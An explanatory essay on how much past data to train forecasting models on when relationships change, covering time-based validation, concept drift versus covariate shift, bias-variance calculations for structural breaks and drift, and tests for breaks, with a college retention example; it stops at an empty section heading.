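# How much past data to train on when the relation being predicted may change: recent years or longer histories

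## The choice of a training window

The training window is the span of past periods whose data a forecaster uses to fit a model. If the relation being predicted stays the same from year to year, the forecaster can use all the available data. The choice of window is harder when the relation may have changed, because a long window supplies more cases but a short one keeps to cases that resemble the present.

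Suppose a college wants to predict each autumn which new students will return a year later, so that advisers can reach those at risk of leaving. It has twelve years of records, covering everyone who entered from 2010 to 2021, and needs predictions for the 2022 entrants. It must decide whether to train on the last three years or all twelve.

In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar real case, using data on 1,307,789 first-time students who entered 23 community colleges in a southern US state over the same twelve autumns. They trained on histories that began in different years but all ended in 2020, then tested on the 2021 entrants. Lengthening the history helped at some colleges, made little difference at others, and at the rest helped up to a point and then hurt.

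A college that trains on everything since 2010 and adds a class each year uses its full history, which economists usually call an expanding or recursive window. A college that always trains on the latest three classes uses a sliding window, or rolling window: when the outcomes for 2022 come in, that class joins the training data and 2019 drops out. (Yao and colleagues also write of an expanding window, but theirs expands backwards, from 2020 towards 2010.)

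### Why the test has to come later

The college can check its choice of training window on students whose outcomes it already knows. A common method in machine learning is the random split, which shuffles all the records, fits the model on most of them and tests it on the rest. This puts students from 2021 in both the training set and the test set, so the model is tested on 2021 after training on other students from that year. In real use, its training data will include nobody from the year it predicts. If something changed that year, the random split will largely miss the resulting loss of accuracy.

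A time split trains on earlier periods and tests on later ones, for example on 2010–2020 and then 2021. How much its results differ from those of a random split varies a good deal. Most comparisons use the AUROC (many papers write AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, say a student who returned above a student who left. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Aeolus* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) fitted seven models of late arrival to 287,845 flights from the first half of June 2024. All seven scored higher under a random split than under a time split, with an average AUROC of 0.639 against 0.582. The time split thus removed about two fifths of the models' apparent advantage over guessing.

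Advertising data gave a less regular result. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, trained three models to predict clicks on ten days of online ads. On the test day nearest to the training data, the random split overestimated AUROC by about 0.014 compared with the time split. Liu then moved the training window forward by one day, and the difference on the new nearest day was almost zero. Part of the first gap may come from training size, since the random split had 20% more training rows in the first comparison but only 1% more in the second. On later test days the overestimate returned, at 0.009 to 0.019.

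Splitting data by year tests how well a model predicts the future only if the training years come before the test years. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, holds out each entry class in turn and trains on all the others. The paper describes this as mimicking the use of past classes to predict a new one, but for every class except the last, the training data include students who entered later. *CAPIRE* (2025), on the same kind of problem, keeps the years in order. It trains on the entrants of 2004–2010 and tests on those of 2011–2012, then trains on 2004–2012 and tests on 2013–2014, and so on up to 2019.

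### A changed relation or a changed mix

Data can change over time through covariate shift or concept drift. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), while their relation to the outcome stays the same. Concept drift is a change in that relation, P(Y|X), the chance of each outcome given the inputs.

Suppose the college knows one thing about each new student: whether the high-school grade average was high. The figures below are invented.

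| | Share with high grades | Return rate, high grades | Return rate, others | Overall return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier years | 40% | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Covariate shift only | 60% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| Concept drift only | 40% | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Both | 60% | 70% | 50% | 62% |

Under covariate shift alone, the overall rate rises by six points, but a model trained on the earlier years still gives every student the right chance. It would be less reliable if the college had rarely admitted students like the new ones, because the old records would contain little information about them. Under concept drift alone, the college admits the same mix of students as before, and the old model overstates the chances of every student with high grades by ten points. When both happen together, the overall rate returns to 62%, so a dean who watches only that figure will see no change.

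Something like the case in the last row seems to have happened in American schools. Sanchez (2024), in *How Has the Predictive Validity of HSGPA and ACT Composite Score…*, followed 61,110 students into 32 colleges in one state. Between the 2018 and 2022 entrants at four-year colleges, the average high-school GPA rose from 3.48 to 3.59, while the average number of credit hours earned in the first year fell from 32.37 to 31.56. Over much of the grade range, the same GPA predicted fewer hours after 2020 than before, and the prediction held only above about 3.8. The relation between hours and scores on the ACT, an admissions test, stayed roughly stable. Sanchez works for the company that sells the test, so the comparison between GPA and ACT scores calls for some caution, but the drop in what a given GPA predicts does not depend on that comparison. ACT's *High School Grade Inflation and Academically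 Discrepant College Readiness Indicators* (2026) adds that students whose grades overstate their preparation may be more likely to leave early, the outcome the college in the example wants to predict.

Papers define drift differently. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, list "real drift" for a change in P(Y|X) and "virtual drift" or "data drift" for a change in P(X), and note that some authors reserve "concept shift" for abrupt changes. Yao and colleagues use "concept shift" for any change in P(Y|X). The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) counts any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes as concept drift. Drift reported in this wide sense may be only a change in the mix of cases, P(X), which by itself is a weak reason to discard old data.

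A forecaster can detect a change in P(X) without outcomes but typically needs them to detect a change in P(Y|X), as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) points out. The college can compare this autumn's entrants with last year's in the first week of term, but it has to wait a year to learn whether grades still predict outcomes in the same way.

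### The shapes drift can take

Drift can be sudden. *Learning under Concept Drift: An Overview* (Žliobaitė, 2010) gives the example of a newspaper reader who suddenly becomes interested in New Zealand meat prices because she has to write an article about them. At the college, a new rule on financial aid might suddenly change the link between income and returning. When drift happens at one date and the relation is stable again afterwards, economists call it a structural break. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) uses a model with one set of regression coefficients up to the break and another from then on.

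Slow change comes in two forms, and writers often use "gradual" for both. In gradual drift, strictly defined, an old and a new relation coexist and the new one covers more and more cases, as when a college moves its departments to a new advising system one at a time. In incremental drift, a single relation changes a little each year, as with steady grade inflation. Data then become less useful as they age, but there is no date at which they stop being useful.

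An old relation can also return. A recession may change who stays in college, and the next recession may change it in a similar way, so records from ten years ago could describe the coming year better than last year's do. Hinder and colleagues count seasons among the causes of this reoccurring drift. Žliobaitė reserves the term for returns whose timing can't be known in advance, which excludes seasons with a known period. The disagreement matters less if the forecaster gives the model the month as an input, because an ordinary season is then part of X and the relation need not change.

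A difference between years may be random noise rather than drift, which is a change in the process behind the data. A return rate can go from 61% one year to 64% the next purely by chance while that process stays the same.

### What speaks for each window

The argument for recent data assumes that the next period will work like the latest ones. Žliobaitė observes that this assumption is very common and rarely explicit. Suppose the return rate among students with high grades fell from 80% to 70% three years ago, and the college admits the same number of them each year. A full history of twelve years, nine at 80% and three at 70%, then gives an estimate of 77.5%, while the last three years alone give 70%, apart from chance variation.

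A longer history reduces the error that comes from small samples. If a college admits only 20 students of a certain kind each year, three years supply 60 cases, and a rate estimated from them will typically be off by five or six points. Twelve years supply 240 cases, which roughly halves the typical error if nothing has changed. If the college admits 2,000 such students a year, the error from small numbers nearly vanishes for this one rate, and older data add much less. But real models estimate many quantities at once, some of them for rare kinds of student, so older data can still help. A long history also covers conditions that may be missing from the three most recent years.

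A long training window can cause bias, the systematic error from fitting to an outdated relation, while a short one can cause variance, the random error from fitting to too few cases. The textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows both in a simulated economy where the true relation between inflation and economic activity is known and changes over time. A 40-period window gives an erratic estimate, and a 160-period window gives a smooth estimate that lags far behind the true relation. The 80-period window performs best of the three, but the book concludes that no window length is always best.

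People often choose the training window by habit. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) calls the usual choice ad hoc. Banking rules set minimum lengths, such as 250 observations, and researchers pick 250 or 500 days for risk forecasts and five or ten years for portfolios.

### Start, end and weights

People debating whether to use old or recent data often conflate three decisions: where the training window starts, where it ends, and how much weight each period in it gets.

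The college's question of whether to train on three years of data or twelve is about when the training window should start. Yao and colleagues isolate the effect of the start year by varying it while keeping 2020 as the last training year.

The end of the window depends on how often the forecaster retrains the model and how soon outcomes are known. The training lag is the gap between the last period used for training and the period being predicted. The college learns only in autumn 2022 which of its 2021 entrants came back, so if it wants predictions in August 2022, before the new class arrives, the last class it can train on is 2020. The lag is then two years, regardless of when the window starts.

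Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, measured how a lag between the training data and the test period affects results. They kept the validation set (cases set aside to tune the model) and the later test set fixed, and moved the training data closer to the test period. Results improved by 1.62% on average over three kinds of model. They also found that drawing the validation set at random from the past beat the usual practice of using the newest cases for it by about 2%, even though the final test was still on later data. This was partly because the random draw freed the newest cases for training. However, it made results much less stable from run to run, and a time-ordered split without the lag did equally well.

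*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of training data and the frequency of retraining as separate questions. On records of computing jobs from Alibaba, a model that was never retrained ended with an AUROC at least 4% below those of the retrained models, while the choice between a sliding window and the full history changed AUROC by about 1%. Someone who compares a newly fitted model trained on three years of data with a full-history model fitted two years ago will attribute to the short window a gain that came from retraining.

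The remaining decision is how much weight to give each period. A window counts each period either fully or not at all. The college could instead use all twelve classes and give more weight to recent ones. If it counted the latest class fully, the class before it at 80%, the one before that at 64%, and so on, the oldest would still count for about 9%.

### Measuring the error

The mean squared forecast error is the expected squared difference between forecast and outcome. If a return counts as 1 and a departure as 0, and the return rate of students with high grades has fallen to 70%, a forecast of 0.70 for each of them has a mean squared forecast error of 0.21. No forecast based only on their grades can have a lower error, because the remaining variation is chance. The forecast from the full history, 0.775, has an error of about 0.2156. The difference of 0.0056 is the excess error, which comes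 from estimating the model. Pesaran and Timmermann divide it further into a bias term and a term for estimation noise.

The choice of window affects only the excess error. In this example, a forecast that is wrong by seven and a half points raises the total error by less than 3%, so two windows with similar total errors can differ greatly in how well they capture the relation.

The AUROC can miss the difference entirely, since it depends only on the order in which a model ranks people. A model that gives students with high grades 77.5% and the others 50% has the same AUROC as one that gives them 70% and 50%, because both rank the students in the same order. In Liu's ad data, at the second start date, the simplest of the three models had almost the same AUROC under both splits on the nearest day, but its calibration error, the mismatch between predicted and observed click rates, was about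 half as large under the random split as under the time split. A college can tolerate such an error if it only needs to know which students to call first, but the error matters more if the college bases next year's budget on the number of students it expects to return.

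## Why recent data can predict better, and when older data still helps

In a simple case, a forecaster can calculate the bias and variance of each training window to find which has the smaller excess error.

### One break in an average

Suppose the forecaster has no input variables and predicts a single quantity by averaging its past outcomes. The true mean changed once, by d. There are n₁ cases from before this break and n₂ from after it, and individual outcomes scatter around the true mean with variance s².

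An average of the new cases alone has no bias. Its excess error is just its variance:

s²/n₂

Using every case lowers the variance to s²/(n₁+n₂), but the old cases pull the average away from the new mean. They make up n₁/(n₁+n₂) of the data, so the forecast is off by that share of d. The excess error is the square of this bias plus the variance:

(n₁·d/(n₁+n₂))² + s²/(n₁+n₂)

With a little algebra, the full history has the smaller error when

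d² < s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The right-hand side is the variance of the gap between the old average and the new one. The full history therefore predicts better if the break is smaller than the typical gap that chance alone would produce between the two averages. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) finds the same result for linear regression, where the two approaches are equally accurate when the break equals one standard deviation of that gap.

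With 30 old cases, 10 new ones and s = 1, the two windows tie at a break of about 0.37. The table gives the excess error for several break sizes, along with the lowest error from adding only some of the old cases.

| Break d | 10 new cases only | Best mix (old cases added) | All 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.048 (30) | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.072 (13) | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.090 (3) | 0.166 |
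| 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.099 (1) | 0.588 |
| 2.0 | 0.100 | 0.100 (0) | 2.275 |

At d = 0.3, the full history gives a lower error than the new cases alone, 0.076 against 0.100, even though the mean has changed. At d = 0.5, the full history does much worse than the new cases alone, but adding three old cases to the new ones lowers the error to 0.090. A few old cases add little bias. With 3 of them among 13, the bias is 0.115, which squares to 0.013, while the variance falls from 0.100 to 0.077. As more old cases are added, the squared bias rises and each further case reduces the variance by less. The first old case lowers the error unless the break is larger than about one standard deviation of individual outcomes.

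Discarding old data that are still good adds at most s²/n₂, here 0.1, to the expected squared error. Keeping all the old data after a large break can add any amount, because the squared bias grows with d².

Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, work out this model in full. When the best window includes only part of the old data, its excess error is s²/n₂ − s⁴/(4d²n₂²). The full history is the best window only if d² is below half the threshold given above, which in the example means a break under 0.26. They also compare total errors, including noise, for 100 cases of which only the last five come after the break. With a break of half a standard deviation, the total error is 3% lower using the five new cases alone than using the full history, and 6% lower using the best window. With a break of two standard deviations, it is 74% lower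 using either. After a large break, the exact number of old cases therefore matters little, as long as there are few of them.

Squared error penalizes a forecast that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount, but for some users one of these errors is worse. Li and colleagues warn that a fixed window can dilute the extreme losses of a new crisis with calmer earlier data, so a bank may underestimate its risk.

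The same arithmetic applies to the college whose return rate among students with high grades fell from 80% to 70% three years ago. Suppose the noise variance of a single student's outcome is 0.21 in every year. If the college admits 20 such students a year, training on the last three years gives an excess error of 0.0035 and training on all twelve gives 0.0065, so it should drop the old data. If it admits only five a year, the figures are 0.0140 and 0.0091, so it should train on all twelve years, even though nine of them came before the drop. Its estimate of the return rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 12 if it used only the last three years.

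### Regression with one break

Pesaran and Timmermann extend the calculation to linear regression with any number of inputs. Starting the window earlier, they show, never lowers the squared bias. It does lower the variance, as long as the old cases are no noisier than the new ones. The best window may then reach back past the break, and the best share of old cases is larger if

- the break in the coefficients is small,
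- the noise is higher after the break than before it, or
- few cases have come in since the break.

Each old case carries more information if old outcomes scattered less around the true relation. In the example with 10 new cases and d = 0.5, halving the noise variance of the old cases lowers the error of the three-case mix from 0.090 to 0.081. If the variance is doubled instead, adding even one old case increases the error. For yes-or-no outcomes, the noise variance is p(1−p), where p is the chance of a yes, so a change in p usually changes the noise too. When the college's return rate fell from 80% to 70%, the variance rose from 0.16 to 0.21, which slightly strengthens the case for using the older records.

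If the noise and the mix of inputs stay the same, the best share of old cases in the training data for a simple average is s²/(2n₂d²), provided the archive holds that many. With d = 0.5 and 10 new cases, this gives 20%, or two and a half old cases, which agrees with the three in the table. In a regression, the change in the prediction for the case at hand replaces d, and the best share also tends to rise with the number of inputs.

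The best window depends on how much the prediction has changed, so it can differ from one person to the next. At the college, the return rate fell only among students with high grades. For the other students there has been no break, so the whole history is useful. Using a single window for the whole model means compromising between the two groups.

Pesaran and Timmermann also average the error over all the cases a forecaster might meet, for a model with one input that varies around zero. In this model, the best window includes more old data if the input varies little compared with the noise, because a change in the coefficient then affects the forecasts less. Such a coefficient is also harder to estimate than a mean. With 10 new cases, a break of 0.5, and input and noise variances of 1, their formula gives an excess error of 0.125 without old data. The excess error is lowest, at 0.110, with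 four old cases.

These results assume that there is one break, that errors are uncorrelated over time, and that no new break occurs in the forecast period. They also assume that the inputs are strictly exogenous, meaning independent of the errors at every date. This excludes models that use last year's outcome to predict this year's, which are very common in economics. Pesaran and Timmermann accept that strict exogeneity often fails in practice, but they assume it because it makes the results clear.

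To see what happens without it, they simulated series in which each value depends partly on the one before. Each series has 100 periods, and the forecaster knows the date of the break. The table divides the total error of a model fitted only to data after the break by that of a model fitted to the full history, so a figure below 1 means that the recent data did better.

| What changed at the break | 75 periods since the break | 50 periods | 25 periods |
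|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the last value, large fall | 0.560 | 0.455 | 0.410 |
| Effect of the other input, small rise | 0.911 | 0.803 | 0.750 |
| Noise only, standard deviation up from 1 to 4 | 1.019 | 1.060 | 1.174 |
| Noise only, standard deviation down from 1 to 0.5 | 1.004 | 1.030 | 1.136 |

Recent data predicted better than the full history whenever a coefficient changed, and worse whenever only the noise changed. Even in the last row, where the old data were noisier than the new, including the 75 older periods improved predictions because they followed the same relation. In the first two rows, the advantage of recent data grew as the break came later, because the full history then held more outdated cases. This is consistent with the condition about few new cases, which concerns how many old cases to add, not whether to keep them all.

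The simulations give less support to adding a carefully chosen share of old data. When a coefficient changed, estimating the best share to include did no better than starting at the break, even when the break date was known. The forecaster still has to estimate the size of the break, and errors in that estimate cancelled the small gain expected in theory.

### A relation that drifts all the time

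A simple model of incremental drift is the random walk, in which the true mean moves each year by a random step with standard deviation t, up or down with equal chance. Let there be m cases a year, and let the forecaster average the last n years. The excess error is then roughly

t²n/3 + s²/(mn)

The second term is the variance of an average of mn cases. The first is the expected squared distance between the latest true mean and the average of the true means over the window. It grows only in proportion to n because random steps partly cancel. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

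n = (s/t)·√(3/m) years

With s = 1 and t = 0.05, the best window is about 35 years at one case a year and about three and a half years at a hundred cases a year. The approximate excess errors are:

| Window | 1 case a year | 10 cases a year | 100 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.336 | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| 12 years | 0.093 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 35 years | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

The relation drifts at the same speed in all three columns, so two forecasters can agree on that speed and still be right to choose windows that differ by a factor of ten. If the college's return rate drifts by about one percentage point a year, the formula gives a window of 18 years for a group of 20 students a year, which is longer than the college's records, and less than two years for a group of 2,000 a year.

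Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, derive formulas of this kind for linear regression, both for one break and for random-walk drift. They assume changes so small that no test would be sure to detect them, even in a very large sample. Changes this small make the window hard to choose, whereas a huge break is easy to see. For random-walk drift, they give the best starting point, as a fraction of the sample, for three speeds of drift. In a sample of 100 periods, these speeds correspond to steps of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 noise standard deviations per period. The best starting points are 0, 0.65 and 0.83, so the best windows are all 100 periods, the last 35 and the last 17, respectively.

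Forecasters already assume steps of about this size. Those who weight data by age instead of using a window often multiply an observation's weight by 0.95 to 0.99 for each period of age. Pesaran and colleagues calculate that a factor of 0.95 is right for random-walk drift with steps of about 0.05 standard deviations of the noise, and 0.98 for steps of about 0.02.

Hirano and Wright also point out that starting too early and starting too late add different amounts of error, and that the size of the break determines which is worse. With 100 cases, a break in the middle and s = 1, their formula for one break gives an excess error of 0.020 for starting exactly at the break and 0.025 for starting ten cases too late. Starting ten cases too early gives 0.044 if the break is one standard deviation, but only 0.018 if it is a fifth of one. A forecaster who is unsure of the break's date should therefore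 err towards a shorter window if they suspect a large break, and a longer one if they suspect a small break.

### Steady and smooth change

A trend moves the relation the same way every year, whereas random steps partly cancel. If the true mean rises by g each year, the average of the last n years lags behind it by roughly gn/2, so the squared bias grows with n² instead of n. The best window is then about the cube root of 2s²/(mg²). With s = 1 and g = 0.05, this is about nine years at one case a year and two years at a hundred. In the random-walk example, where the yearly changes were the same size, the best window at one case a year was 35 years. A forecaster needs to know both how large past changes were and whether they tended to continue or reverse.

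Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, prove that when each coefficient keeps changing along an unknown smooth curve, the best window length grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of periods in the sample. Unlike Pesaran and Timmermann's proof, theirs allows past outcomes among the inputs.

If the relation changes steadily by a total of G over T periods, an estimate from the latest n periods lags the current relation by about Gn/(2T). For a given G, the squared bias is therefore proportional to n²/T², while the variance is proportional to 1/n. Their sum is smallest when n³ is proportional to T², which gives the exponent of 2/3 in n ∝ T^(2/3). If T grows eightfold, the best window becomes four times as long but covers half as much of the sample, as a fraction, as before.

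In this theory, the total change in the relation stays the same as T grows, so a larger sample traces the same curve in finer detail, as when a forecaster moves from yearly to monthly data. If the noise in different months is independent, twelve times as many observations call for a window with about five times as many, which covers less than half as many years. But if a college finds records for ten earlier years and the relation keeps changing at the same yearly pace, the best window stays the same. Inoue and colleagues say that the rate is no use for setting a window in practice, because it includes an unknown constant. Two forecasters with the same T may need very different windows if one relation changes faster than the other.

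Machine-learning theory extends the same trade-off beyond averages and linear regressions. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) describes it for any model fitted by minimising a loss, such as the squared error. A longer window brings the average loss on the training data closer to its expected value over that window, but that expected value may be further from the expected loss today. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives an upper limit on the error from using the latest r cases. One part of the limit shrinks roughly as 1/√r, and the other is the largest distance between the current distribution of the data and any earlier one in the window.

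This limit holds whatever form the drift takes, but it can be higher than necessary. One unusual year in a long window raises it as much as a lasting change of the same size, even though one year has little effect on a twenty-year average. The limit also depends on change in the whole distribution, so a new mix of cases can raise it even when the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

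### Drift after the training data end

The relation can also change during the training lag. If it follows a random walk, each year of lag adds t² to the excess error whatever the window, so the lag doesn't change which window is best.

The lag matters more when there are more cases each year. With t = 0.05, a two-year lag adds 0.005 to the excess error. At one case a year, the best window has an excess error of about 0.058 before the lag, so the addition is minor. At a hundred cases a year, that error is only 0.006, and the lag nearly doubles it. A large college may therefore gain more from getting outcomes into the training data a year sooner than from further refining its choice of starting year.

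With a steady trend, a long lag is a further reason to prefer recent data. The lag adds the same amount to the bias of every window, but this raises the squared bias more for longer windows, whose bias is already larger. If the mean rises by 0.05 a year, going from a one-year to a two-year lag adds 0.0125 to the squared bias of a three-year window and 0.035 to that of a twelve-year window.

### What the argument for recent data needs

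Training on three years of data instead of twelve makes sense only if the relation drifts fast enough to outweigh the loss of cases. According to the random-walk formula, for a return rate near 70% in a group of 20 students a year, three and twelve years of data predict equally well when the rate drifts by about 3 percentage points a year. In a group of 2,000 students a year, they predict equally well when it drifts by 0.3 points a year.

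The recent data must also include enough cases to fit the model. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest using at least two to three times as many cases as the model has unknown coefficients. By this rule, a regression with 40 coefficients would need at least 80 to 120 cases, which a small programme may not collect in three years.

The argument also holds only if the future continues the recent past. In the example with 30 old cases, 10 new cases and a break of 0.5, if the mean returns to its old value just before the forecast period, the average of the new cases is off by 0.5 and has an excess error of 0.35. The average of the full history has an excess error of 0.041, although it had the larger error while the new mean lasted. Pesaran and Timmermann note that with several breaks, coefficients may keep moving in one direction, which makes early data less useful, or return towards earlier values,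 which can make early data more useful than later data. A forecaster who cannot rule out such a return has to judge how likely it is before discarding data from the years when the coefficients were near those earlier values.

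## Testing whether the relation has changed enough to matter

The calculations so far treated the size of the change as known, but in practice a forecaster has to infer it from the data. The standard statistical tests help to decide whether the relation changed at all, but the choice of window depends on whether it changed so much that including the old data makes predictions less accurate.

In the earlier example with 30 old cases and 10 new ones, a break of 0.3 was real but too small to justify dropping the old data. This can happen however many cases there are. With 3,000 old cases and 1,000 new ones, the break at which the two windows forecast equally well falls from 0.37 to 0.037, and a forecaster should still keep the old data if the real break is smaller than that.

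### Tests for any change

Sometimes the forecaster knows when the relation may have changed, for example because the college rewrote its aid rules that year. The usual tool is then the Chow test (1960). The coefficients are β up to the break date and β + δ afterwards, and the null hypothesis is that δ = 0, meaning that the relation did not change.

In *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle*, Stock (2004) explains the simplest version of the test, which has one input. The forecaster adds a second copy of the input to the regression, set to zero on one side of the suspected date of the change. The coefficient on this copy measures the change. The forecaster rejects stability at the 5% level if the coefficient is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen in only 5% of samples if nothing had changed. A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's chance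 error.

Usually nobody knows the date of a possible change. Trying every date and keeping the most striking result would produce too many false alarms, because each date is another chance to pass 1.96. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, showed how to allow for this in a wide class of models. With one coefficient, and candidate dates limited to the middle 70% of the sample, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.95. With several coefficients, the forecaster uses a Wald statistic, which combines the changes in all the coefficients relative to their standard errors. The forecaster computes this statistic at each candidate date and takes the largest value. Economists call this the sup-Wald test, or the Quandt likelihood ratio test.

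Limiting the dates to the middle 70% excludes splits that would leave very few cases on one side. With twelve years of records, this limit removes nearly two years at each end, so the test has no candidate date in the most recent year, the one a forecaster would most like to check.

The standard critical values also require the distribution of the inputs to be stable. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, points out that a break in the mean or variance of the inputs changes the distribution of the sup-Wald statistic. A college that has started to admit a different mix of students therefore can't rely on these values, even though it is testing only the relation between inputs and outcomes.

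Stock reports sup-Wald results for ten quarterly US series from 1959 to 2002, using a model that predicts each series from its own last four values. The test rejected stability for six of them, including employment, inflation and two interest rates. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) showed no sign of a change in the coefficients, although it became much steadier, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points in the 1980s and 1.5 from 1990 to 2001. Only the noise seems to have changed, and in Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations of that case, the full history did better than recent data.

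### A test for whether the change matters

Boot and Pick replace the null hypothesis of no break with one of a break of exactly the size at which forecasts from the full sample and from the post-break data have the same expected squared error. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that dropping the old data will improve the forecast.

If the date is known, the two forecasts tie at a break of one standard error, the threshold derived in the previous section. A break of that size pushes the ordinary test past 1.96 in about 17% of samples. To keep such rejections down to 5%, the estimated change has to exceed 2.65 standard errors. (In squared form, as Boot and Pick give them, the two critical values are 3.84 and 7.00.)

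Their statistic also differs from the ordinary one by measuring the change in the prediction for the case at hand rather than the change in the coefficients. A large change in the coefficient on high-school grades has little effect on the prediction for a student whose grades are near the point where the old and new lines cross, while a small change can matter a good deal for a student with extreme grades. The test can therefore lead to dropping the old data for one forecast and keeping them for another.

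If the date is unknown, the test has three steps:

1. For each possible break date, simulate many samples to find the break size at which the two forecasts tie, given that the forecaster has to estimate the date.
2. For each date and its tie size, find the critical value that the largest Wald statistic exceeds in only 5% of samples.
3. Compute the Wald statistic at every candidate date in the real data. The date with the largest value is the estimated break date. If that value exceeds the critical value for that date, train on the data after the break, and otherwise on the full sample.

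The table shows the results of the first two steps, in standard errors of the estimated change. The last column converts the tie size into standard deviations of individual outcomes, for a forecaster averaging 100 cases.

| Part of the sample before the break | Tie, date known | Tie, date unknown | Critical value | Tie in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 2.99 | 4.9 | 0.84 |
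| 50% | 1 | 1.95 | 4.1 | 0.39 |
| 85% | 1 | 1.18 | 3.4 | 0.33 |

The sup-Wald test rejects the hypothesis of no break when the break reaches about 3.0 standard errors, wherever it falls in the sample. An early break only just large enough for the test to reject is therefore about the size at which modelling the break forecasts no better than ignoring it.

Not knowing the date of the change raises the tie size because the estimated date will often be wrong. An estimate that is too late excludes good cases and increases the variance. An estimate that is too early includes some cases from before the change and adds bias, although the previous section showed that a few such cases may lower the total error.

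The position of the break matters partly because an early break leaves plenty of new cases, so adding a few old ones helps little. It also matters because the limit on candidate dates skews the estimate. If the true break is near the start of the sample, few earlier dates are available, so the estimate tends to be too late, which wastes good data. If the break is near the end, the estimate tends to be too early, which does less harm.

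Boot and Pick's test makes the full history the default, so it can keep old data that make forecasts worse. Suppose the break is 0.7 in the earlier example with 30 old cases, 10 new ones and a known break date. The full history then has an excess error of 0.301, three times that of the new cases alone. But the estimated change will exceed the test's threshold of 2.65 standard errors in only about 23% of samples, so a forecaster who relies on the test will usually keep using the old data. The ordinary test would reject in about 48% of samples. Which test is better for a forecaster depends on how common breaks of this size are compared with smaller ones.

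### How often breaks matter in economic data

Boot and Pick applied both tests to 130 monthly US economic series, such as output, employment, prices and interest rates. They forecast each series one month ahead from July 1970 to October 2015, each time fitting the model to the previous ten years of data. The model used either the last value of the series or the last six, and they allowed for breaks only in its constant term.

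| | One lag | Six lags |
|---|---|---|
| Samples flagged by the sup-Wald test | 21.9% | 11.4% |
| Samples flagged by Boot and Pick's test | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Reduction in mean squared forecast error from using their test | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The last row compares two forecasters who drop the data before a break whenever their test flags one. It covers only the samples in which at least one test flagged a break, since in the others both forecasters use the same data and make the same forecast. With the one-lag model, the gain in the covered samples ranged from 2.2% for consumption and orders to 12.2% for interest and exchange rates. Over all samples, the gain would be much smaller.

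The two tests differed most when a break lay well in the past. Just after the 2008 financial crisis, they flagged similar numbers of series. From 2010 on, the sup-Wald test still flagged many, while Boot and Pick's test flagged fewer and fewer, because the crisis was moving towards the start of the ten-year samples, leaving more data after it.

These results are good evidence that the sup-Wald test leads forecasters to discard useful data. They are weaker evidence that forecasters should test at all, because they compare one test with another rather than with always keeping the whole sample. The whole sample is also only ten years long. Boot and Pick got similar results with twenty years, but neither result shows whether a forecaster should use fifty.

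An earlier experiment, in Stock and Watson's *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1994; journal version 1996), included forecasters who never test. Stock and Watson took 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993 and formed all 5,700 pairs in which past values of one series might help predict another. At the 10% level, one test rejected stability in over 70% of the pairs and the sup-Wald test in about 60%. If every relation had been stable, each test would have rejected about 10% by chance.

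They then compared sixteen forecasting models on the months from 1979 onwards. Some kept the coefficients estimated up to 1978, some re-estimated them every month on the full history, some used a sliding window of 120 or 240 months, and some let the coefficients follow a random walk. Half of the models used both series in a pair and half used only the series being predicted. In 57% of pairs, a model with fixed coefficients or one re-estimated on the full history had the lowest error. Two-series models with random-walk coefficients had the lowest error in only 10%.

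Adding new data helped more than removing old data. Sliding windows usually did not beat the full history, and they gave less protection against very bad forecasts. The two-series model with the full history was within 1.4% of the best model's error in half the pairs, and at most 8.7% above it in 99% of them. Never updating the coefficients was riskier. Among the one-series models, it gave an error between 4.1% below and 15.8% above that of the full history.

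The tests also did not identify the pairs in which adapting would improve forecasts. Stock and Watson found that their adaptive models, in which they include models re-estimated on the full history, did about equally well whether or not a test had detected instability in the years before 1979. In *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?*, a short summary of his work with Boot, Pick quotes their published conclusion that statistically significant variation may be "only marginally significant from a forecasting perspective".

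Some economic relations change enough to matter. Stock gives the example of the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, as a predictor of US growth. Adding the spread to a model that used only past growth cut the mean squared forecast error by about half between 1971 and 1984, but multiplied it by two and a half between 1985 and 1999.

### Drift detectors

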